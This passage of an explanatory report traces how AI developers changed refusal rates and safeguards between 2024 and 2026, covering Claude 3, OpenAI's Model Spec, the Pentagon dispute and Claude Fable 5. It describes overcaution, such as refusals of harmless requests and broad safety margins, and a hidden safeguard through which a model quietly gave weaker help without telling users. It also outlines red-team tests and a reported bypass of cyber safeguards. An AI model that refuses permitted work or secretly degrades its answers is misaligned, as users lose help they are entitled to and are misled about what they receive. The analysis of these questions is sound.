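Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. According to the accompanying technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company used feedback from customers and users to build a set of harmless prompts that the previous model, Claude 2.1, tended to refuse, then used that set to guide improvements. In one example, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help plan a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a structure for the book.

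Anthropic also tested its models on about 200 harmless prompts from XSTest. Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of them, and Claude 3 Opus wrongly refused 9%.

Anthropic itself describes the link between complaints and this change. Public rankings could have had little influence on it, because SpeechMap was still a year away and The Future of Free Speech had published its first test only in February 2024, a month before the release.

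Anthropic presents Claude 3's lower refusal rate as the result of better distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than a higher threshold for refusing. It tested the models on toxic and non-toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and reported that they recognised real harm while refusing harmless prompts much less often. Opus, the most capable Claude 3 model, also made fewer wrong refusals on XSTest than the smaller models, which fits the idea that more capable models are better at making this distinction. But toxic conversations are often just offensive, so the WildChat test is weak evidence about how the models handle requests for help with weapons. Anthropic also warned that models trained to be more helpful "may also lean towards harmful behaviors".

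The company's rules may help explain why it did badly in later tests of political speech despite this improvement. Its usage policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, so a model trained to follow it might refuse to write a campaign post even if it became very good at recognising a harmless novel.

### Refusal rates as a selling point

Other companies have since promoted their own reductions in refusals, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected several examples from 2025. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Google wrote that it had worked on Gemini 2.5 "specifically to reduce refusals" of harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with high-level information instead of refusing. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions",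 a training approach that focuses on whether the answer is safe and aims to reduce outright refusals.

Companies advertise fewer refusals, so they evidently think customers want them. The announcements are much weaker evidence of why refusals fell. Meta published its figure in April 2025, the month SpeechMap launched, so SpeechMap is very unlikely to have influenced how Meta trained the model.

The figures also depend heavily on who chose the prompts. Llama 4 answered 95% of The Future of Free Speech's prompts, which is fairly close to what Meta claimed. But when the Oversight Board asked a Llama 4 model for critical material about restrictive governments, the model refused 30% of the time. Meta's figure could be accurate for the topics Meta tested. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies to disclose which topics they test.

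In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard on AI development work would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a news report titled *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. This is a share of all traffic, not a rate of mistaken refusals, and it can hide a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of what they sent. They may well send more than average, which would lower that share, but they would still notice the safeguard far more than the 0.03% figure suggests.

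Anthropic's decision to make that safeguard visible came even faster than xAI's response to its score. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the change two days after the model's release.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has changed its written rules as well as its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". A major revision in February 2025 committed the company to "intellectual freedom" and to the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) made clear that detailed instructions for building a bomb remained forbidden.

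On paper, OpenAI's revised Model Spec let the model say more about contested topics but kept the existing rules on hazardous requests, including those about weapons and cyberattacks. The revision came out before SpeechMap existed, and OpenAI attributed it to feedback on the first version, alignment research and experience with real users. OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and it made some changes as a result.

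Politics is another possible explanation. ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies* connects the revision to changes technology companies were making in response to the new Trump administration. The timing fits, since the revision appeared about three weeks after the inauguration. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the administration, and a 63-page document replacing a 10-page one probably took more than three weeks to prepare.

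OpenAI also tested how well its models followed the Spec. They followed it significantly better than the company's best system from May 2024, and OpenAI credited most of the improvement to better alignment rather than to the new rules. The test covered the whole Spec, so it doesn't measure refusals separately.

OpenAI did not rank high on SpeechMap despite the new commitment. One possible reason is that the revised Spec encourages thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", while SpeechMap tests whether models will write contentious speech, much of it one-sided. In The Future of Free Speech's test, GPT-5 refused only requests for Facebook posts, which fits this explanation.

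OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This reason concerns the models' capabilities rather than how often they refuse. Minimising harm still includes respecting firm safety boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

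Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found the red lines unchanged and the overall approach similar. He objected that the highest level of rules, which users can't override, now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, though he noted that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The change in emphasis is a reason to test the models on hazardous requests, but it isn't evidence that they have become more dangerous.

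### The fall in refusals between 2024 and 2025

Outside tests confirm that models became more willing to discuss contested topics. Across the three companies that The Future of Free Speech tested in both 2024 and 2025, the average refusal rate fell from 49% to 19%. Most of the change came from requests for Facebook posts, as the breakdown from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues shows:

| Company | Posts written, 2024 | Posts written, 2025 | Arguments given, 2024 | Arguments given, 2025 |
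|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 56% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The second test used more prompts, but the ratio of posts to arguments barely changed, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the improvement. Refusals also fell more broadly, according to a publication from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. The researchers found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts in 2024, and the figure was about 25% when they repeated the tests in 2025.

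Instead of refusing, some models may now argue the opposite of what the user requested, which is less obvious. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) describes a separate test in which Princeton University researchers asked for social media posts opposing a particular view. Some models wrote posts supporting that view 22% of the time.

Neither comparison shows why refusals fell. The companies knew about the 2025 ranking because the researchers invited them to comment on the questionnaire and the findings, but that doesn't show they changed their models in response. The researchers had also seen signs of greater openness by April 2025, when SpeechMap was just launching, so SpeechMap can't have caused that part of the change.

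Claude 3, Llama 4, the February 2025 Model Spec and a change of government in the United States also came between the two tests. Customer complaints are a documented cause of the change at Anthropic, and better training probably contributed at several companies. Political pressure was also growing. In early 2025, as AIM Research reported, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks, both close to Donald Trump, accused AI companies of systematically suppressing conservative views. A company worried about that accusation had a reason to answer more political requests whether or not anyone ranked it.

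## Government pressure to loosen and to tighten

In July 2025, the US government wrote the accusation that AI companies suppress conservative views into its purchasing policy. Since then, officials have pressed the companies over the political slant of their models' answers and over what customers may use the models for. Their main demands did not include helping ordinary users with weapons or cyberattacks. Lawsuits, regulators and new laws push companies to tighten safeguards, but only part of this pressure concerns help with weapons or cyberattacks.

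### Political slant

The purchasing policy is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

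The order sets no rule on refusals. As an example of bias, it mentions a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. The objection is to unequal treatment, so a developer could meet it by refusing such requests for every race.

In December, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued the guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It told agencies to ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more may ask which outputs the vendor's safety filters restrict and how the model performs on matched pairs of political prompts. The guidance doesn't require a vendor to remove any filter. But agencies may use these disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in advance,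 so a vendor could in principle lose a contract because of a strict filter.

A vendor that won't correct a biased model can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. But complying looks fairly easy, because the order lets vendors satisfy the neutrality rule partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. The order came too late to explain much of the fall in refusals that The Future of Free Speech measured in 2025. Two of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already on the market when it was issued.

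Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, applied cruder pressure that same month, after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI demanding internal records on how they shape answers, and suggested that they might lose the legal protection that online platforms have. As The Verge pointed out, Microsoft's chatbot had declined to rank the presidents.

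Pressure of this kind could increase or reduce refusals. If an unwelcome opinion from a chatbot brings a letter from a prosecutor, the developer's safest course may be to have it refuse all such questions, although Microsoft's chatbot refused and the company got a letter anyway. Officials didn't ask for looser safeguards on hazardous requests in either case.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

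The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, and the model's refusals played almost no part in it. The military uses Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, under a separate usage policy. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see how the military used the model.

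The court record includes one real problem with refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency access that suited its work. Fixing the problem for one customer in this way doesn't require looser safeguards for everyone.

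In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar language be added to all Pentagon AI contracts within 180 days (Gates 2026, *Legal Report*). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

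Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, as Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. The Pentagon also worried about whether commanders could rely on Claude during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception.

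Amodei refused the ultimatum. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under a military procurement law. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. Michael's message to Amodei the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, "I think we are very close here," counted against the officials.

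The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported. Some still thought it went too far. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to military needs. If the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses, the Pentagon can't be sure what it will be able to do.

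On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in the case about the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), two of the three judges held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough evidence to consider the model unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

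Lin's ruling therefore blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

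The appeals ruling could affect refusals as well as contracts. If restrictions built into a model can make its supplier a security risk, any company that wants military business has a reason to remove them. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But a company can build a separate version for the military, as Anthropic did, and keep the safeguards on its public models.

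### Whether OpenAI's contract shows a race

According to the race argument, when one company loosens its safeguards, its rivals face more pressure to do the same. Part of that mechanism was at work here, because having willing rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. By June, according to MeriTalk's account of Michael's remarks, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other providers and was deploying models from OpenAI and Google across classified networks.

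Anthropic did not follow its rivals, however. It kept both exceptions, and told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over these losses, and Lin's early injunction limited the damage. Even so, no permissiveness ranking threatens a company with losses close to that size.

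This is only modest evidence that a cautious company would resist a ranking. The two exceptions were public, and Anthropic described its usage limits as part of its founding purpose. A company might defend a public promise despite serious consequences and still quietly raise the threshold of a classifier that outsiders can't inspect.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI conceded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". The difference may be that Anthropic wanted limits that didn't depend on the law, whereas OpenAI's terms, if they only follow the law, would loosen whenever it did.

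Consumers put pressure on AI companies in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. Gates reported that at least 1.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, and that Altman was updating the agreement within days. Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to Liang. In the two-company game, a company that keeps its safeguards loses business when its rival loosens. Anthropic did lose a large customer, but its refusal to give way also seems to have attracted many consumers.

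The Pentagon case is therefore decent evidence that a powerful buyer can play suppliers off against each other over contract terms. It does little to show that refusal scores drive a race toward weaker safeguards, because no ranking was involved and nothing in the dispute shows that OpenAI's public models became more likely to answer hazardous requests.

### Lawsuits, investigations and the White House accord

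Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies.

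These cases, together with private suits such as the Raine family's, could cost OpenAI a great deal, and they give a company strong reasons to handle self-harm more carefully. But most of the alleged harm was to the users themselves, so a company could settle every such case without changing the classifier that screens questions about viruses or exploits. It might also respond by refusing ordinary medical questions more often.

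The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

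The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised strong safeguards and then secretly weakened them. That would discourage the hidden loosening that outsiders find hardest to detect. But a company can also reduce the risk of FTC action by promising less. If a developer never claimed to block dangerous requests, the commission would have no such claim to call deceptive, although it could still argue that the product was unfair to consumers.

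In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord also covers xAI, the maker of Grok, because SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. That could be a real change for xAI, because reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

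The accord is voluntary, however, and the six companies in it do not include Mistral or the Chinese developers. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027. The accord's protection against spillover will depend on what the auditors examine. They would catch far more by testing models before and after each update on a private set of requests that should be refused than by checking that the company had a safety team and the required documents.

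### Laws for the largest developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable models, and these come closest to regulating hazardous requests.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
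| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Test for and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Help with a cyberattack that a person directs seems to fall outside that definition, even though people already use AI this way. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its law, covers weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. xAI signed only the code's chapter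 on safety and security, so a company can be permissive about political speech and still accept duties on severe risks.

None of these laws sets a maximum rate of unsafe compliance. In California a developer must follow the framework it has published, but it may change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully loosen a safeguard if it disclosed the change. Disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists would find out, and rivals couldn't claim to be responding to rumours.

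The maximum fines in California and the EU differ greatly. In the two-company game, loosening stopped benefiting a company once the added liability, L, reached 1. If one unit of payoff is worth $10 million, as before, California's maximum fine for one violation adds only 0.1 to L, even if the company is certain to pay. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 150 units, so a one-in-150 chance of paying it would add 1 to L. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that loosens its safeguards hasn't necessarily broken the law.

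The US government has also worked against some of these laws. On the day Vought issued the procurement guidance, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The guidance lets agencies ask vendors how they have modified their models to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. A company that tightened a safeguard to comply with EU or California law might have to explain the change to a federal agency buying its model.

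### Whether the costs offset the pressure to refuse less

For self-harm and other injuries to users, the pressure to tighten safeguards probably outweighs the pressure to loosen them. Companies face many lawsuits over these injuries, the evidence is often easy to trace, and the best-known permissiveness rankings don't reward companies for answering requests that could lead to such harm. On contested speech, however, US officials mostly complain about bias, and there is little pressure on companies to refuse more. Looser safeguards there needn't be a problem, as long as the loosening stays confined to political requests.

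Legal pressure is weakest on safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks. The US laws that address such help most directly carry small fines, and the EU's larger fines are still new. Lawsuits after a major disaster are a limited threat because a company can pay only so much. These legal costs therefore seem too small to stop a company that badly wants to loosen its safeguards, although they give an already cautious company another reason to stay cautious. The US federal government can act much faster than the courts. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

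## Releases that were changed or withdrawn

The two models were Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Over the next six months, the company tightened Fable 5's safeguards once, loosened them twice, made a hidden safeguard visible, and then paused the general release of new frontier models. It explained most of these decisions in public, so the case is unusually well documented. Google, OpenAI and xAI have also withdrawn or changed products after public anger.

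A company can change a safeguard by shifting its threshold, making it better at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones, changing what it forbids, or changing whether users can see it working. When a safeguard loosens, the figure to check is the miss rate, the share of hazardous requests it lets through.

### A cautious launch

When Anthropic previewed this class of model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. In the month before the public launch on 9 June, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards. The resulting classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

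Anthropic said it used broad filters because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. It later wrote that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biology teacher would have triggered them with almost every question and a novelist might never have done so.

At launch, the company published some evidence on whether its safeguards missed harmful requests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards). Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found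 none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Some security experts warned that the guardrails might not be sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. But Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought they were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

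Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said it expected fewer harmless requests to trigger a fallback as testing continued. Anthropic was therefore planning to loosen the filters before most customers had tried them, so their complaints can't fully explain what it did later.

### The safety margin

Many of the needless refusals came from what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which corresponds to a lower threshold in the bell-curve model.

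The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the filter. If the requests just beyond the filter are probably harmless, the user gains nothing dangerous. Without a margin, the same jailbreak would expose the behavior that the company most wants to block.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are trained to tell apart:

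| Category | Examples | How Fable 5's classifiers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Meant to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Meant to block until Anthropic could better limit access to legitimate users |
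| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allowed many requests but blocked a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs or malware | Not meant to block, though the margin caught some requests |

High-risk dual use includes much of the daily work of professional security testers. Anthropic doesn't regard blocking such work as a mistake, because only the context separates a tester from an attacker. A customer could therefore call a blocked request over-refusal while Anthropic considers the block correct, so any figure for "false positives" depends on whose categories are used.

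### A hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which Anthropic designed to be invisible to users. In a passage of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing frontier AI. Willison (2026) quoted examples that included systems for training large models and the design of AI chips. Users would still get an answer, but they would not be told that the help was deliberately limited.

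Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and applying a small amount of extra training, according to text Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that the hidden limit would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break that ban.

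A backlash began within hours. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

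By the next day Anthropic had apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now openly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity requests already did. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision on 11 June. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

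Public anger led the developer to replace quietly weakened answers with a visible switch to a weaker model, which was more honest. On a test that counted refusals and included such requests, this change would have lowered the product's ranking, because a tester would probably have counted the weakened answers as complete but could count a visible switch as a refusal.

### Nineteen days offline

On Friday 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut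 off access to both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Fable 5's special abilities and involved only routine defensive work.

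This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in playing down the bypass. But others can check the comparison with weaker models, because most of those models were on sale.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier trained to catch the reported technique. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well it would block others. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, and it gave no overall miss rate.

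If Anthropic's tests are right, the penalty was out of proportion to the danger, because the company lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales over something that much weaker models could do. A company that has been through this has a reason to keep a wider safety margin than the likely harm would justify. The risk of such a loss deters companies from loosening safeguards much more than a $1 million fine does, at least for American companies whose models officials are watching closely.

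Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The scale combines scores for how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily attackers could use it, and how easily they could discover it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, even if it is easy to find.

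The Amazon bypass would presumably be level 0 by Anthropic's account, so Anthropic would benefit if officials adopted the scale. Officials might still be wise to adopt a similar one. If every bypass can lead to a ban, companies will put their effort into preventing embarrassing reports, and some of that effort would do more good against dangerous bypasses.

### The August change to biology

Fable 5's first biology classifier made little distinction between harmless and dangerous biology questions and blocked nearly all of them. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

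The new version went live on 7 August and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at noticing subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions, and that it had also raised the threshold for blocking so that more requests got through. The categories the company most wanted to block stayed the same.

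The 85% cut in blocked requests did not necessarily increase the danger. Suppose users send 1,000 biology requests, five of them hazardous, and the original filter blocks all 1,000 while the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all five hazardous requests, the update has only removed needless refusals. If they include only three, the new filter misses 40% of the hazardous requests. The company would report an 85% reduction in both cases.

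Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gave no miss rate, so "generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time. The difference matters because the company believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that they could not get elsewhere. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which uses the same biology safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

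The backup model for biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better backup makes a fallback less frustrating for a student, but it may also give more help to someone with bad intentions. Refusal and fallback rates would not show this change.

### Fable 5.1 and permitted vulnerability searches

Cybersecurity customers waited longer, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The release brought roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios described the whole release as an effort to keep customers.

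This is decent evidence that commercial pressure can loosen a safeguard on hazardous subjects, or at least speed up a loosening the company had already planned. The pressure came from people whose own work the filter interrupted, so they didn't need a public ranking to know about it.

Part of the reduction came from letting any Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches of compiled binaries (programs translated into machine code), because attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic also reported that the filter now interrupts far fewer defensive coding tasks, such as patching known flaws. But because the new model was better at hacking, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for the requests it still blocks.

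The 60% figure doesn't separate these effects. If the old filter intervened 100 times, 40 of them on searches of source code, permitting those searches would remove all 40, and the company would need to eliminate only 20 of the other 60 to report a 60% reduction. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the figure as a fall in false positives, but some of the old blocks were intentional and would count as mistakes only under the new rules.

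The new rules also seem inconsistent with the model's withdrawal in June. Amazon's researchers had mainly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. If they were working from source code, the behavior that took the model off the market was an approved use less than three months later. Either the government overreacted in June or Anthropic had become too lax by September. The tests on weaker models make government overreaction the more likely explanation.

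This time Anthropic did publish figures on misses. It measured the share of harmful cyber requests that the classifiers flagged, which was close to 100% for Fable 5.1. That is reassuring, but a test with scores this high can't reveal small differences between versions. The categories also follow the company's current policy, so the test presumably no longer counts answering a request to search source code as a miss.

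Outside testers provided harder evidence:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
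- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that sought answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Even Gray Swan's result, zero successes in 100 attempts, is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. But these tests make it unlikely that the September update created a large gap in the safeguards. Fable 5.1 was also about as hard to break as Fable 5 when Anthropic tested it with its own automated attacker, which could make 400 attempts at each task and start again after a block.

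Without the classifiers, the results are less comfortable. Anthropic also tested the underlying model on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas, from violent extremism to illegal drugs:

| | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, through the API | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, through the API | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, in the Claude app | 0.46% | 0.59% |
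| Fable 5.1, in the Claude app | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The newer model gave unsafe answers noticeably more often than the older one when used through the API with no system prompt. In the app, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, the rate of unsafe answers stayed level and needless refusals fell by about two fifths. Judged by refusals alone, the newer model would have looked better in both settings.

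The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because most of the shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline these requests and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic graded such answers strictly. But Fable 5.1, again tested without the classifiers, also did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, so its extra safeguards matter more.

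### The November pause

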